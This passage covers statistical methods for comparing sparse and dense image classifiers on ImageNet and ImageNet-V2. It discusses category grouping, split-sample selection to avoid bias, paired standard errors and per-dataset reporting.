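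Losses in accuracy can be measured more reliably over larger groups of categories. ImageNet's dog breeds together have more than 5,000 test images, enough to detect a loss of one or two percentage points with paired comparisons. Researchers should choose such groups before looking at the results. Alternatively, they could use half the test images to find the categories that seem worst affected, then measure the loss in those categories on the other half. This removes the bias that comes from using the same images to pick the worst categories and measure their loss.

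### Tests on different kinds of images

A sparse network may also do better or worse than a dense one on images unlike those it was trained on. In some earlier experiments, sparsity helped with added noise and restyled pictures, but Sparse CLIP did slightly worse than its dense counterpart on new photographs and sketches.

ImageNet-V2 is a modest test because its photographs are new but show the same categories. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with three procedures, reaching accuracies of 80.4%, 79.8% and 78.1% on the usual images and 68.7%, 67.9% and 66.1% on ImageNet-V2. Accuracy fell by about 12 points in each case, but the order stayed the same and the gaps grew only slightly. A sparse network and a standard one can be compared in the same way. If the gap between them is much larger on the new photographs, the usual test understates how much sparsity reduces accuracy.

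ImageNet-V2 has too few images to show that a sparse classifier's accuracy loss is very small. With 10,000 images and 1,200 disagreements between the two classifiers, the paired standard error is 0.35 points. Even if the measured difference were zero, the upper bound on the loss would be 0.57 points, so the comparison could not show that the loss is within a 0.5-point margin. Researchers would need a wider margin or more images.

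A fair comparison also reports accuracy separately for each kind of image. One large gain can raise the average over several test sets, as it did for Sparse CLIP, even if accuracy falls on the images that matter most to a particular user.
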